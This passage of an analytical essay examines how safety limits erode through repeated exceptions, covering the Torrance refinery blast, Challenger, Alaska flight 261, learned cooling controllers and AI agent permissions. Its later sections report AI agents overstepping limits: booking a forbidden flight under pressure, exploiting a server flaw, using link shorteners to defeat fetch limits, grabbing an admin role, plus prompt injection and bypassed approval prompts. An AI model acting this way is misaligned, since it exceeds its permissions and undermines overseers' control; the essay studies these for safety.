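| Catalyst layer on the closed valve | Present | Missing, because six years of wear had left a gap of about 16 square inches |
| Pressure in the column holding the oil vapor | About half the 2015 level | About 8.5 pounds per square inch above atmospheric |
| Steam to the reactor's main pipe during the work | About 6,500 to 7,000 pounds an hour | Reduced to about 7,500 |
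| Minimum steam flow in the variance | 2,000 pounds an hour | The same |

In 2015 the crew sent slightly more steam through that pipe than in 2012, and more than three times the variance's minimum of 2,000. This was not enough, because the other barrier was gone and the pressure on the far side had doubled. CSB found no calculation supporting that minimum in either year. The variance also required the valve to be closed but did not mention a catalyst layer, although the engineers who wrote it had discussed the need for one.

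Earlier postponements had caused both changes. ExxonMobil's document on the valve assumed four to five years between overhauls, but the next overhaul was due after more than six. The higher pressure came from a leaking heat exchanger. Staff should have cleaned and inspected it in September 2013 but could not isolate it while the unit was running, so they left it until the same overhaul, in June 2015.

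On the morning of the explosion, steam was leaking from the opened pipe, which showed that the valve was not sealing. A manager wrote in meeting notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" An operator told CSB that when they asked whether the steam flow should be much higher, a supervisor said the engineers had looked at it. Managers had the steam reduced so workers could get near the pipe. Oil vapor then flowed backward and at 8:48 a.m. reached the pollution-control device, which sparks in normal operation.

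Four contract workers sought first aid for injuries from running away. A large piece of debris landed on scaffolding around tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. The refinery ran at reduced capacity for more than a year, which raised gasoline prices and cost California drivers an estimated $2.4 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*. State penalties totaled $566,600, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB's Top Torrance Recommendation Concerns Variances* (2017).

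The success in 2012 was very weak evidence. By the formula behind the rule of three, one trial without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Reusing the variance would have been reasonable if someone had confirmed that its conditions still held, and CSB now advises that check for any saved exception. CSB also recommends that a varied team, including an experienced operator, review each exception before approval. An engineer might not have known that the usual steam flow in standby was far higher than 2,000 pounds an hour, but the operator who asked the question evidently did.

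### Objections to the concept

One objection is that people recognize normalization of deviance only after an accident. Investigators who know which seal failed can pick out every memo about it, but people at the time were also reading thousands of memos about other parts. Vaughan takes this objection seriously. In her account, damage on one flight followed by several clean flights looked like a problem solved, and later the damage was so common that it stopped standing out. Even the famous warnings were less clear than they seem now. In a 1977 memo, one engineer called "no change" to the joint unacceptable, but the same engineer later worked on changes that NASA adopted.

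NASA could have recognized some of the danger without hindsight. The commission judged that the briefing NASA headquarters received in August 1985 was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. NASA already had the data needed for the comparison with temperature. At any point, a reviewer could have asked whether NASA would have approved the current damage if somebody had proposed it before the first flight.

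A second objection is that most deviations harm nobody. More than 700 shuttle parts were in the same criticality category as the booster joint, and the words "acceptable risk" appeared throughout the program. Investigators who studied only the joint would see a pattern leading to disaster and miss the many similar patterns that didn't. The concept therefore can't predict accidents, but it can identify decisions in which the evidence has become weaker than people think. A reviewer who finds an exception on its sixth renewal has a reason to check the margin, which may well be adequate.

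Some rules are wrong, and an organization that treats every departure from a rule as decay will never correct them. NASA's old hydrogen limit for the Moon rocket, for example, was stricter than the hazard required as long as the inert gas worked. NASA raised that limit after tests, but it had also tested the shuttle's O-rings, so testing alone doesn't separate the two cases. The hydrogen tests addressed the danger that the old limit guarded against, and NASA then changed the limit openly. With the O-rings, the design standard of no hot gas on the rings stayed in place while reviewers accepted more and more damage. When a rule is too strict, the remedy is to change it, because a permanent exception misleads everyone who reads only the rule.

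### Exceptions that expire

Airlines use exceptions that expire by default. An airliner can fly safely with some equipment out of order, and the regulator approves a minimum equipment list for each airline, specifying which items may be broken and under what conditions. In the United States, each item has a repair category that sets a time limit, and the count starts the day after the crew or mechanics record the fault.

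| Category | Time allowed for the repair |
|---|---|
| A | The period stated for that item |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

Airlines with the right authorization can extend a B or C limit once, and must notify the Federal Aviation Administration when they do. They can't extend A or D limits themselves. When the time runs out, the aircraft stays on the ground until mechanics repair the item.

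This system avoids several of the problems at NASA and Torrance. Engineers and regulators set the limits in advance, when no passengers are waiting at the gate. The time allowed depends on the item, so a mechanic who is short of parts can't choose a longer period. Many items come with steps that mechanics or pilots must carry out each time, such as disconnecting the faulty unit or flying at a lower altitude. When the time runs out, the aircraft can't legally fly unless somebody acts, so nobody has to make the unpopular decision to end the exception.

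If a mechanic resets a faulty computer and closes the entry, the repair period starts again when the same fault returns the next day. Someone therefore has to count repeated faults as well as overdue ones.

A plant can use the same idea by allowing riskier exceptions for less time. For two exceptions to add the same total risk, one that lasts 120 days must add a fortieth as much risk per day as one that lasts 3 days. Renewals upset this balance because the risk accumulates. Suppose that running the reactor with a faulty part adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every ten days. Each time a manager reviews a request for ten more days, the added risk is only 1 in 10,000. After a year of renewals, the plant has taken on a total risk of about 0.36%, which no manager ever approved. If an accident costs $200 million, the expected loss is about $720,000.

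The first request for an exception has to explain why it is needed, what could go wrong and which safeguards will replace the missing one. A request for renewal should have to show more:

- **The current state of every condition in the original approval, from a new check.** At Torrance, this would have meant looking for the catalyst layer and measuring the pressure on both sides of the valve.
- **What happened during the exception, compared with the original standard.** Comparing it with the previous renewal would hide gradual growth. For the O-rings, the comparison would have been with no hot gas on the rings.
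- **Whether the original reason has held up.** If the first approval relied on a stronger leak check, and gas then gets past a seal that passed it, the renewal needs a new argument.
- **Why the repair isn't finished, and the date when it will be.** In October 1985 a Thiokol manager opened a report on the O-ring repair effort with the word "HELP!" and wrote that others in the company were delaying it. Anyone deciding on the next waiver needed to know that.
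- **The total time and the total added risk since the first approval.**
- **The agreement of someone who did not approve the last one**, and who has no production target, along with any objections from the people who run the equipment.

The person who approves the renewal also needs a real option to refuse. For the reactor, the manager could provisionally schedule a shutdown for the day the exception expires and have the parts and crew ready. The exception would then end that day unless someone decided to cancel the shutdown.

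## Widening the limits of learned controllers and AI agents

When a temporary exception expires, a plant returns to a standard that engineers worked out beforehand. Learned controllers, which use operating data to learn how their actions affect a system, often have no such standard, and staff write many of the limits for the first time when they install the controller. Widening a limit later may therefore correct a bad first guess, or it may remove a needed margin. The best-documented cases come from the cooling of large buildings. AI agents raise the same question, because their limits are permissions that vendors and users wrote recently and are already loosening.

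### Google's narrow boundaries

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centers. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out by hand. They told the developers that this took too much effort and asked whether the program could save as much energy without them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that followed, which controls the cooling directly.

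Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different actions would affect energy use. It drops any action whose predictions are too uncertain. From the rest, it picks the one that is predicted to use the least energy within safety limits that the operators wrote. A local control system in the building then checks that action against a second list of limits. Operators can take back control at any time.

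Gamble and Gao write that Google chose to give up some savings and confine the system to a narrow operating range. They say the company would expand the range "as the technology matures" but name no test for maturity. Savings rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months, which they attribute to more training data. An engineer estimating the benefit of a wider range at the start of those months would have had to subtract the savings that more data would bring anyway.

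Later public reports on whether Google expanded the range are hard to find. It is also unclear whether the controller uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trying actions and measuring the results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case. This matters for limits because a program that has to try new actions will sometimes test the edge of its range on purpose.

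### Eighty-three limits written from scratch

A later project, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), gives a much fuller account of how limits change. It tested a learned controller on chillers, which make cold water for air conditioning, at a university campus and at a site with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centers. The new controller had to beat rule-based controllers provided by Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems.

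The buildings' managers had never needed to write their limits in a form that a program could use. They could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable when they saw it, but found it hard to list every unacceptable one in advance. Working with Trane and the researchers, they arrived at 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on measured outcomes.

Every five minutes, the controller generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the 59 action limits. Neural networks predict the energy use and the 24 outcomes for each combination. The controller discards every combination predicted to break an outcome limit. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally tries a less certain one to learn from the result.

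The learned controller and Trane's controller ran each site on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues excluded data from the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

The list of limits turned out to be too strict. Sometimes no combination of settings satisfied all of them, and some outcome limits were so tight that both the older controller and the learned one broke them. The team also regularly compared the two controllers' decisions, and several times found that the older one had made a move that the learned one would also have made if the limits had allowed it. The team then worked with Trane to relax those limits.

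This comparison serves as a shadow price, which the learned controller doesn't calculate. If the best permitted combination would use 500 kilowatts and the best discarded one 480, the limit appears to add 20 kilowatts. That figure is more doubtful than the $80 in the invented reactor, because the networks were trained on little data from the forbidden region. In early versions, the networks' predictions often didn't depend on the settings at all, since the older controller had rarely varied them.

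Luo and colleagues couldn't measure how much each of their changes contributed, so nobody knows what share of the 9% and 13% savings came from wider limits. Savings grew during the tests, but the networks also got more data, the team fixed software, and the weather cooled.

### Repairing a limit or using up its margin

Relaxing these limits partly corrected a bad specification. The older controller had already run the plant at the forbidden settings, so the new limit was tighter than normal practice, probably by accident. Where both controllers broke a limit, the plant could not stay within it. The building management system also had its own safety checks, which could alter an action before it reached the equipment, and these stayed in place when a limit on the learned controller was relaxed.

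But the request resembles many bad ones. An engineer says that the plant has run beyond this limit before without incident and that the controller would save money there. ExxonMobil's managers had a similar argument at Torrance, because the old exception had worked once.

Widening a limit is risky partly because a controller that gains from a setting uses it far more than its predecessor did. Suppose that cooling water below 20 °C saves energy but can make a chiller shut itself down. Last year the older controller let the water fall to 18 °C for 50 hours, without a shutdown. After someone lowers the learned controller's limit from 20 to 18 °C, it spends 1,000 hours a year below 20 °C. If the chance of a shutdown is 1 in 1,000 for each of those hours, the older controller would have caused about one shutdown in 20 years, and the learned one causes about one a year. The 50 hours without a shutdown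 were too few to reveal this risk, since by the rule of three they are compatible with a chance of up to 6% an hour.

The two controllers may also use colder water under different conditions. The older one may have done so only on cool nights with one chiller running, while the learned one would do so whenever its networks predict a saving. A reviewer can check by listing the hours when the older controller went past the proposed limit and comparing the weather, the load and the equipment in use.

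The review at the two sites also looked only for moves that the old controller made and the new one couldn't, so it could find limits that were too tight but not ones that were too loose. The opposite comparison would list moves that the new controller makes and the old one never did. Luo and colleagues mention one such move. Their controller sometimes produced colder cooling water than Trane's did, which they present as a source of savings. This may well have been safe, but a team that examines only blocked savings will keep relaxing limits without ever finding one to tighten.

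Trane's involvement helped because it knew the equipment. But Trane was also a partner in the experiment, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. Someone in charge of the limits who had no stake in the result could have asked why each one was set where it was before agreeing to move it.

### Running closer to a limit that nobody has moved

A learned controller can also approach a limit without anyone editing it. Luo and colleagues train several networks on the same data and use the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. For an upper limit, the controller keeps a combination of settings only if

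μ + α × σ ≤ *u*

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread, *u* is the limit and α is a number that engineers choose. Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 7 °C, α is 2 and σ is 0.4 degrees. The controller then accepts predictions up to 6.2 °C. If an engineer lowers α to 1, it accepts predictions up to 6.6 °C, although the limit is still 7. Lowering α therefore widens a limit much as lowering a penalty weight does in predictive control.

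The same thing happens when α stays at 2 and σ falls to 0.2. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day, and σ should shrink as data accumulate. Running closer to the limit is reasonable if the predictions have improved, but networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake. The temperature sensors in these buildings drifted, and their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. Luo and colleagues report that the controller learned to correct for some miscalibration. Still, if the sensor for a limited temperature reads half a degree low, all the networks can predict the same wrong value, and σ will stay small. Checking the sensor against a freshly calibrated one would reveal the error.

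Reports from 2026 contain little about what happened to such limits over longer periods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the work with Trane as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews learned cooling control in general and concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. Managers deciding on a wider limit today can find figures for a few months of savings, but hardly any for several years of operation beyond the original limits.

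### Permissions as limits

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Its limits are mostly permissions. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user to approve each command and file change. The approval prompt works like an interlock that a person must release each time.

Users loosen the approval requirement in ways plant engineers would recognize. They can write a rule that always allows a certain kind of command, which is a standing exception with no end date, or they can bypass the checks by starting the agent in a mode that skips them. Anthropic put the word "dangerously" in the name of one setting that skips the checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes these choices to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. A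 sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools, is safer, but somebody has to configure it for every new capability.

Both kinds of loosening are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands automatically, and almost all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. Users approved 97% of the prompts they did see. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands.

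Google's data-center operators also began by approving each of the automated system's actions and grew tired of the work. Google then removed the manual step and let the system act directly, but it added a second list of limits. A user who turns off an AI agent's approval prompts may have no other safeguard.

### Rehberger's argument

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, applies Vaughan's concept of normalization of deviance to companies that trust the output of language models. Rehberger argues that the AI industry is repeating the failure behind the Challenger accident.

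Rehberger's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* starts from the claim that language models don't follow instructions reliably. An attacker can make this worse through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. The software around the model therefore has to check the output before the agent acts on it. Rehberger argues that companies skip more and more of these checks because "it worked last time," and that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Shortcuts meant to be temporary become the starting point for the next decision, competition rewards speed, and people eventually forget what the checks were for. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, quotes the essay with approval and wonders whether anyone will care before an attack causes real economic harm.

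The part about clean records is sound, as the reactor's disturbances show. Suppose a company's agents have completed 1,000 sessions without a successful attack, but only two of those sessions contained a hidden instruction. The record then includes only two trials, and resisting both attacks is compatible with an attack succeeding up to 78% of the time.

The comparison with NASA fits less well. NASA's engineers formally reviewed each departure from a design standard, and anyone could measure the drift against that standard. A user who clicks "don't ask again" has reviewed nothing, which is closer to the habit at Texas City. The rule that a person should approve every command was a vendor's cautious first setting. Like the limits on the learned cooling controller, it may have been badly specified from the start, and abandoning a check that doesn't work doesn't necessarily make anyone less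 safe.

### From approving to monitoring

Anthropic interprets its users' behavior more favorably in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). People who have completed fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

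The figures are compatible with that reading but don't establish it. An agent that needs no approval may do more in each turn, which gives the user more occasions to interrupt. A user with a constant 1% chance of interrupting after each action would interrupt about 5% of five-action turns and about 9% of nine-action turns, without being any more watchful. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, and they may have trusted it more from the beginning.

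In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have stopped harm, but most interruptions look like ordinary steering.

Monitoring, like an alarm, also helps only if someone has time to respond. A user can stop an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong file, but probably not one that deletes a database in two seconds. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of its agents' actions through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent takes 200 actions in a session and that rate applies independently to each, the chance that at least one is irreversible is about 80%. Checking irreversible actions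 before they happen is therefore more suitable than relying on monitoring, which suits the rest.

### Replacing the person who approves

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions for individual subscribers and teams. In this mode a program called a classifier reviews each action instead of the user, and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The February figures predate this change, so they describe users who chose automatic approval themselves. In October the company announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps.

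Anthropic supported the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In process plants, an interlock must fail on at most 10% of demands to earn SIL 1, the weakest recognized grade. The classifier narrowly missed that limit, failing on 11%, and the testers failed on 86%. Keeping both would have helped very little, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

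The new default is therefore looser than the written rule but probably stricter than what people did in practice. Auto mode also lets agents run longer, so they have more chances to do harm. If the test results carried over to real use, an agent would have to produce nearly eight times as many dangerous commands (86.4 divided by 11.0) for the classifier to let through as many as users did.

That condition is uncertain. The testers worked in an artificial setting on code that wasn't theirs, and a careful engineer guarding a live database might catch far more than 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The company also has a commercial interest in auto mode, since it reports that business customers using it complete about 25% more code changes. In its comparison of real sessions, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of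 auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones, which is consistent with the experiment. But the comparison covered only sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged, and users had chosen their own modes.

The change also moves authority from users, who used to decide what their agent could do one prompt at a time, to the vendor's classifier, which now decides most cases. People who had deliberately set another default keep it, so users who had already bypassed every check are among the least affected.

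### Agents that overstep their limits

When an operator widens a limit, the setting changes, so a nightly comparison with a reference database can detect it. When an agent oversteps its limit, the setting stays the same, and the only way to detect the violation is to compare the agent's actions with its permissions.

The predictive controllers in a refinery rarely overstep in this sense, because engineers decide which limits are soft and how heavily to penalize breaking them. A rule in an agent's instructions, such as "do not book flights," behaves more like a soft limit whose penalty weight nobody chose or can look up.

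Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, tested how agents behave when they can't complete a task without breaking a rule. In one example, the agent had to get a traveler to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using air travel. It found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After more attempts, it reasoned that the traveler's arrival had to come first and decided, without authorization, to book a flight "as an exception." Given the same task without the urgent wording, the agent refused, explaining that no permitted route was available.

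They simulated such conflicts in four settings, including travel planning and a medical scenario. They measured rule-following as the share of applicable rule checks that the agent passed, averaged over its steps. They counted a task as a success if the agent reached the goal, even by breaking a rule. If the goal was impossible within the rules, they also counted a justified refusal as a success.

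| Model | Rule-following, low to high pressure | Task success, low to high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% to 54.5% | 60.9% to 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% to 46.8% | 66.3% to 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% to 32.8% | 12.2% to 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% to 39.7% | 48.1% to 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% to 32.2% | 13.1% to 9.2% |

Rule-following fell in all five models, but success rose in only two. The other three broke more rules without succeeding more often, which weakens Jiang and Tang's interpretation that the models were strategically trading safety for success. Their claim that better reasoning makes the problem worse is also weakly supported. They had GPT-4o score how elaborately each model justified its violations, and it gave itself the highest score. Llama-3-70B scored higher than both Qwen models, yet its rule-following fell the least.

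Neither stating the rules more prominently nor asking the agent to criticize its own plan stopped the decline in rule-following. Jiang and Tang had more success when they separated the part of the agent that plans from the messages about urgency and failure. This shrank the drop from 22 percentage points to 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 13 to 5 for Qwen3-32B, though Qwen's drop was smaller partly because the agent followed fewer rules to begin with. Under pressure, Qwen followed the rules better when they were stated prominently (40.9%) than when planning was separated (35.4%).

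The percentages come from 2024 and 2025 models in simulated tasks, so they are weak evidence about the agents that companies sell now. But the pattern also occurs in real work. Anthropic describes two cases from its own offices in which the classifier stopped Claude. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control.

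An agent also needs an acceptable way to stop when a limit blocks its task. In Anthropic's February sample, when Claude stopped by itself, 12% of the time it was to request missing credentials or access, and 11% of the time it was to request approval. These requests are the agent's equivalent of asking the limit owner. A company that counts every such stop as a failure gives its developers a reason to train agents to stop less often.

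### Limits tightened after incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of overstepping on real systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judges that the real-world impact was minimal.

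The link-shortening cases show that enforcing a limit in software isn't always enough. The fetching tool's limit didn't depend on Claude's willingness to obey, but Claude found a form of request that the tool accepted even though it defeated the limit's purpose. A similar problem occurs in plants when a closed hand valve leaves a pressure sensor with a normal reading.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Later in October, following a series of incidents, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In November, OpenAI set out its wider approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which begins with containing models in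 isolated environments during research. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

The 35 seconds are only the last part of the response time in the alarm calculation. Someone first has to notice the problem and decide to stop the model. If that takes five minutes and the agent acts every two seconds, the agent takes about 150 actions before the order to stop and up to 17 after it. The automatic stop avoids the first delay, but only for the event it was built to detect.

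Both companies tightened their limits after publicized incidents, as Cook and Rasmussen would have predicted, and they will likely face pressure to widen them again. Many customers want agents that use the web, and a company that tests only offline may not learn how its agents behave online until customers use them. Requests to restore web access will therefore have a valid safety argument as well as a commercial one.

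Staff can gather some of the evidence for judging that request in an isolated environment, by building imitation websites with blocked paths and counting how often an agent tries to get around them. They need to test many blocked paths, because an agent that works around none of 300 could still have as much as a 1% chance of working around each one. At that rate, it would work around about 10,000 of every million blocked paths it met in real use.

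## Finding out how far limits have moved in total

A company can carefully review every request to widen a limit and still end up with a limit far from the original. Each review compares the proposed value with the current one, and an approved value becomes the baseline for the next review. To find the total change, someone has to compare the current value with the first one.

### Five approved steps

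Suppose the manager of the hypothetical reactor approves the rise from 400 to 402 °C and, over the next few years, four more of the same size. The trip stays at 415 °C, so the margin shrinks from 15 degrees to 5. Each rise is 2 degrees, but the first uses 13% of the remaining margin and the fifth uses 29%.

The risk grows faster than those percentages. The bypass calculation assumed that 1 disturbance in 100 heats the reactor by 15 degrees or more and 5 in 100 heat it by 10 or more. If that pattern continues, 25 in 100 heat it by 5 or more, and each step nearly doubles the number of disturbances that reach the trip. The last column of the table assumes 7.3 disturbances a year, a trip that fails once in 100 demands, and an accident that costs $200 million.

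| Step | Margin before | Share of margin used | Disturbances that reach the trip afterwards | Added accident cost per year, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 to 402 °C | 15 degrees | 13% | 1.9% | $0.13 million |
| 402 to 404 °C | 13 degrees | 15% | 3.6% | $0.25 million |
| 404 to 406 °C | 11 degrees | 18% | 6.9% | $0.48 million |
| 406 to 408 °C | 9 degrees | 22% | 13% | $0.91 million |
| 408 to 410 °C | 7 degrees | 29% | 25% | $1.73 million |

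Each step earns the same $1.4 million a year, but the added risk grows, and the fifth step is the first to lose money on average. A reviewer who treats the fifth step as a repeat of the first will miss this. If every request copies the first one's risk estimate, the five estimates add up to $0.66 million a year, while the true total is $3.5 million.

The effects of changes in different layers multiply. If staff also bypass the trip for 1% of the year, it fails on about 2% of demands instead of 1%. Demands have already risen 25-fold, so an accident of this kind would now be about 50 times as likely as at the start. The shift supervisor who signed for the bypasses saw the risk only double, and the manager saw roughly the same at each temperature step. These figures leave out the response time that operators lose if the alarm setpoint also rises.

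The industry body Offshore Energies UK warns in its *Cumulative Risk Guidelines* that managing each deviation individually may not control the risk of many acting together. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore safety regulator, tells companies in *Operational Risk Assessment* to reassess the cumulative risk when more than one control is impaired, and not to use a risk assessment to justify an intention to keep operating.

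### A register of limits

A limit register is a set of records, one for each limit, that keeps every value the limit has had. The reactor's entry might read:

- Original value: 400 °C
- Reason: 15 degrees below the trip, with 3 for thermometer error, 8 for disturbances and 4 for anything overlooked
- Owner: unit manager
- Changes: five, each with its date, approver, evidence and expected gain
- Total change: 10 degrees, or 67% of the original margin to the trip
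- Related changes: alarm setting, penalty weight, rank and hours of bypass

Plants' existing records don't usually show how far a limit has moved in total. Staff update the master alarm database after each approved change, so the nightly comparison with it finds no mismatch even after five of them. The Slovnaft tool would have the same weakness if engineers rewrote the documented value each time.

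With the register, the plant could also require a new hazard study whenever changes to a limit have used up a fifth of its original margin, which is 3 degrees for the reactor. The second step would trigger that study, while a rule based on the size of each step would not trigger one, however many small steps followed.

### Alaska Airlines flight 261

On January 31, 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people aboard. A long screw that turns inside a nut sets the angle of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The nut's threads had worn until they sheared off, and the pilots lost control of the plane's pitch. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), attributes the wear to insufficient lubrication of this assembly, called the jackscrew.

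Over the preceding years, the airline had lengthened the intervals between lubrications and between end play checks, which measure the gap that wear opens between the threads. The NTSB names both extensions, and the FAA's approval of them, as contributing factors.

| Task | Year | Interval in flight hours | Increase over the previous interval | Multiple of the first interval shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
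| Lubrication | 1987 | 500 | | 1.0 |
| | 1988 | 1,000 | 100% | 2.0 |
| | 1991 | 1,200 | 20% | 2.4 |
| | 1994 | 1,600 | 33% | 3.2 |
| | 1996 | About 2,550 (8 months) | 59% | 5.1 |
| End play check | 1985 | 5,000 | | 1.0 |
| | 1988 | About 6,400 (26 months) | 28% | 1.3 |
| | 1996 | About 9,550 (30 months) | 49% | 1.9 |

(The letter puts the last increase at 55% and the total increase for the checks at almost 200%, but its own hours give 49% and 91%.)

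These steps were poorly justified. Investigators could not determine what justification, if any, the airline gave for the lubrication changes of 1988, 1991 and 1994. In 1996 it cited the manufacturer's new recommendation of 3,600 hours. The group that made that recommendation had not considered the manufacturer's earlier figure of 600 to 900 hours, and Boeing's design engineers did not know about the change. For the end play check, the airline gave the FAA maintenance histories from five airplanes to support longer intervals for a whole package of tasks, and nobody analyzed this check separately. The NTSB objected that the airline and the FAA had apparently treated a lack of recorded jackscrew problems as enough evidence.

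The total depends on which value counts as the original. The 1996 lubrication interval of 2,550 hours was about five times as long as the 1987 interval, but only 3.6 times the 700 hours that the airline had used in 1985. It was also 29% shorter than the manufacturer's latest recommendation, so an auditor who made only that comparison would have concluded that the airline was cautious. But it was more than seven times the 300 to 350 hours specified in the certification documents of the DC-9, the earlier model from which the MD-80 series inherited this design. The DC-9 comparison is the most useful, because tests and service experience suggested that frequent lubrication would let the screw last its design life of 30,000 hours. The NTSB recommended treating a derivative model's interval as an extension if it is longer than the earlier model's for substantially the same part and task. When a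 plant replaces its controller, the register should likewise carry over the history of each limit, or 410 °C will become the new system's original value.

The unit of measurement also mattered. The 1996 change to the end play check lengthened the interval by 15% in months, from 26 to 30, but by half in flight hours, because the planes were also flying about 29% more hours a month. The jackscrew wears with use, so flight hours were the more relevant measure. Alaska was the only US airline without a flight-hour cap on these two intervals.

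Each interval was safer when the other was short. At the expected wear of 0.001 inch per 1,000 hours, the gap between the threads would grow by only about 0.01 inch between checks, even at 9,550 hours. At the last check, in September 1997, mechanics measured the gap at 0.040 inches and then 0.033, against a limit of 0.040. The NTSB estimates that the threads begin to slip at about 0.093. The plane flew nearly 9,000 more hours before the threads failed, so they must have worn at least six times as fast as expected. At a steady rate, a check after 5,000 hours would have found the gap well over the limit, almost 4,000 hours before the threads failed. The next check was due in March 2000, two months after the crash. By then, one missed lubrication left the threads without fresh grease for 5,100 hours instead of 1,000.

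The long interval doesn't explain the accident by itself. Inspections after the crash found reportable problems in six of Alaska's 34 MD-80s, according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). They found none in US Airways' 62, which were also lubricated every 2,500 hours. If the two fleets had been equally prone to problems, the chance of all six being in Alaska's would be about 1 in 700. Something else therefore differed, perhaps how well mechanics did the work, and the longer interval left less room for a poor job.

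The FAA was a limit owner outside the airline and had no revenue to protect, but it still let the maintenance intervals grow. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reports that the board found the FAA had repeatedly done so without good reason. From 1995, the airline's approved program also let it lengthen periodic checks by up to 10% of the current interval without FAA approval. Eight successive 10% extensions would more than double an interval.

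This comparison supports the point that a series of approved steps can add up to a total that nobody reviewed. It doesn't show how fast risk grows in a process plant, because the figures are for maintenance intervals, not controller limits. Wear builds up over thousands of hours, while a disturbance can take a reactor to its trip in minutes.

### What to track between audits

A plant might audit the whole register once a year. Between audits, it can track a few measures already in its records, as long as the people reading them know how each can mislead.

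| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Time the controller spends on each limit | Which limits people will want to widen next | At 410 °C the compressor may become the active limit, so time on the temperature limit can fall while the reactor runs hotter than ever |
| Changes to alarm settings | Margin moving from operators to the trip | A count treats a change of 7 degrees like a change of half a degree, and raising a setting makes the number of alarms look better |
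| Hours of bypass | How often protection is missing | Bypasses in the field that nobody logged, and whether the hours fell during upsets |
| Exceptions renewed | Temporary permission becoming permanent | The count drops to zero if the plant turns the exception into a new rule |
| Limits moved back | Whether anyone ever reverses a change | Removing a forgotten clamp also counts as moving a limit back, although it widens the limit |

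The reactor's peak temperature in each disturbance belongs on the list as well.

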